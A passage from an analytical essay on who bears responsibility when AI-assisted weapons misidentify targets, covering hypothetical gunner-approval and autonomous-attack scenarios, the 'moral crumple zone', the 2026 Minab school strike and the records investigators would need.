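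| Commander who set the rules | Allowed five seconds for approval | Allowed the type, the area, the 20 minutes and attacks without a link |
| Testers | Should know how often gunners catch wrong marks | Should know how often the software is wrong with nobody checking |
| Developers | Chose the training images and the display | Chose the training images and the conditions for attacking |
| State | In breach if its forces skipped feasible checks | In breach on the same test, which is harder to meet on this road |

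In version C, a commander can calculate the risk of misidentification beforehand. On a road with 60 civilian vehicles an hour, an average of 14 pass during the 14 minutes without a link. If the software wrongly marks 5 percent of them as the authorised type, the chance of at least one error is 1 − e^(−14 × 0.05), or about 50 percent. At 1 percent, it is about 13 percent. A commander who had these figures could not have predicted that the software would mark the farm truck, but could hardly call a civilian death unforeseeable.

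Responsibility therefore moves up the chain of command. Version B requires the gunner to approve the strike. Version C requires no approval after the commander's order, which records what the commander was willing to let the aircraft attack. Filler would accept this, because he holds that a commander who authorises attacks on categories of target within set limits has delegated the execution but not the responsibility. A court would still have to establish what the commander knew about the traffic and the error rate. If nobody had measured either, the commander could plead ignorance, and the prosecutor would have to argue that releasing the weapon without asking was reckless.

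### Whether teaming puts crews in a moral crumple zone

Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a situation in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely have prevented, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. This reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although confusing equipment had helped cause them.

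Version B fits this pattern. The gunner is the last person to act, the system records the button press, and the decisions that made the error likely were spread across several offices and years. In the other half of the pattern, which Filler calls "moral car washing", senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control so that blame falls on those at the bottom.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US House of Representatives body that holds hearings but cannot pass laws, heard testimony on the same problem. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She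 said that in Ukraine AI had cut some decisions from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. Her testimony agrees with the simulator studies in which crews lost track of what their aircraft were doing, though it was not based on a new experiment.

It is less certain that crews end up with the blame. The NTSB partly blamed the pilot for the Predator B crash near Nogales, but US investigators cleared the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. Nobody lost a career over the Kabul strike either, so military investigators may be as likely to excuse everyone as to single out the operator, and neither outcome changes the time limit or the display.

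Investigators can judge the gunner more fairly by asking what other gunners would have done. They could show ten people with similar training the same picture for the same five seconds. If eight approve the strike, replacing the gunner will not prevent another wrongful strike. If only one does, the gunner's conduct deserves closer examination.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

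There is no evidence that manned-unmanned teaming played any part in the strike. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the published accounts do not describe a crew directing uncrewed aircraft. AI probably proposed the site as a target, but the Pentagon has not confirmed this. According to the published accounts, people, not software, decided to attack.

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat identified a US Tomahawk from video and satellite pictures. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated targeting data. The school had once been part of a naval base, but satellite pictures show a wall had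 separated it from the base since 2015. By mid-September, the US government had not directly accepted responsibility, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

#### What AI did

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer has said publicly that US forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes, in the Iran campaign (Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Its role at Minab is known only from unnamed people involved in the internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. As EconoTimes relays their account, military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven recommended it among the sites for the first day, and some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to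 staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

Semafor's earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited sources who blamed people working from old information. The two accounts are compatible. People may have left the wrong label in the records, and the software may then have added it to a target list before anyone checked it, much as Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) suggests. If so, the error resembles version B in that a person approved what software had proposed. But the school had stood there for years, so planners could have checked it long before the war, whereas a gunner cannot check a truck that far in advance.

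#### Whether it was a war crime

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not legally binding. The mission concluded that the attackers aimed at the school building, which does not mean they knew it was a school. The mission's case rests on recklessness. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), it called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and pointed to poor verification and outdated intelligence.

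Lawyers have criticised the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects it in its title, and Rona thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026). A finding that US forces broke the law by failing to take feasible precautions would be easier to support, because it needs no proof of anyone's state of mind. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* reached that conclusion.

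The Pentagon's full inquiry could settle much of this. It began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published them.

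### What investigators would need

The 1988 shootdown by the USS Vincennes shows why records matter. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system had labelled the Iranian airliner with a fighter jet icon and that the crew deferred to the system. Kahn and colleagues instead blame the crew for overriding a correct identification. These accounts lead to opposite remedies. The ship's recordings settled one point by showing that the airliner was climbing, although members of the crew had reported it descending.

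For the farm truck, investigators would need at least:

- every cue the software produced on the mission, with its score and the threshold in force, including the cues the gunner rejected
- the exact picture on the gunner's screen, and what other views were available
- the times at which the mark appeared, the gunner first looked at it and the gunner approved
- the software version, saved so that investigators can run the same images through it again
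- each control handoff, with the settings on both sides and what the operators told each other
- the state of the data link and the aircraft's instructions for losing it
- the commander's rules, and the test results the commander had seen.

The rejected cues show how the gunner usually worked. Forty approvals in a row, each within two seconds, suggest a habit that supervisors should have noticed. If the gunner approved some cues and refused others, that suggests the gunner was checking them and the picture in this case was misleading. The test results matter most for the commander, because they help to show whether the commander acted recklessly or out of ignorance.

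Miller would allow the use of autonomous weapons only if commanders can find out why a weapon did something unexpected, because otherwise they cannot meet their duty to investigate. Filler warns that accountability requires a person to answer for the result, not just a record of how the system reached it. At Nogales, a log of repeated console freezes did not prevent the crash.

A strike by a launched effect can be hard to investigate because it destroys the aircraft and anything stored on board. In version B, the helicopter can keep a copy of what the gunner saw. In version C, the link has failed, so the aircraft's last images never reach the helicopter. Unless another aircraft was watching, investigators would have the order and the wreckage but no record of why the software chose the truck.
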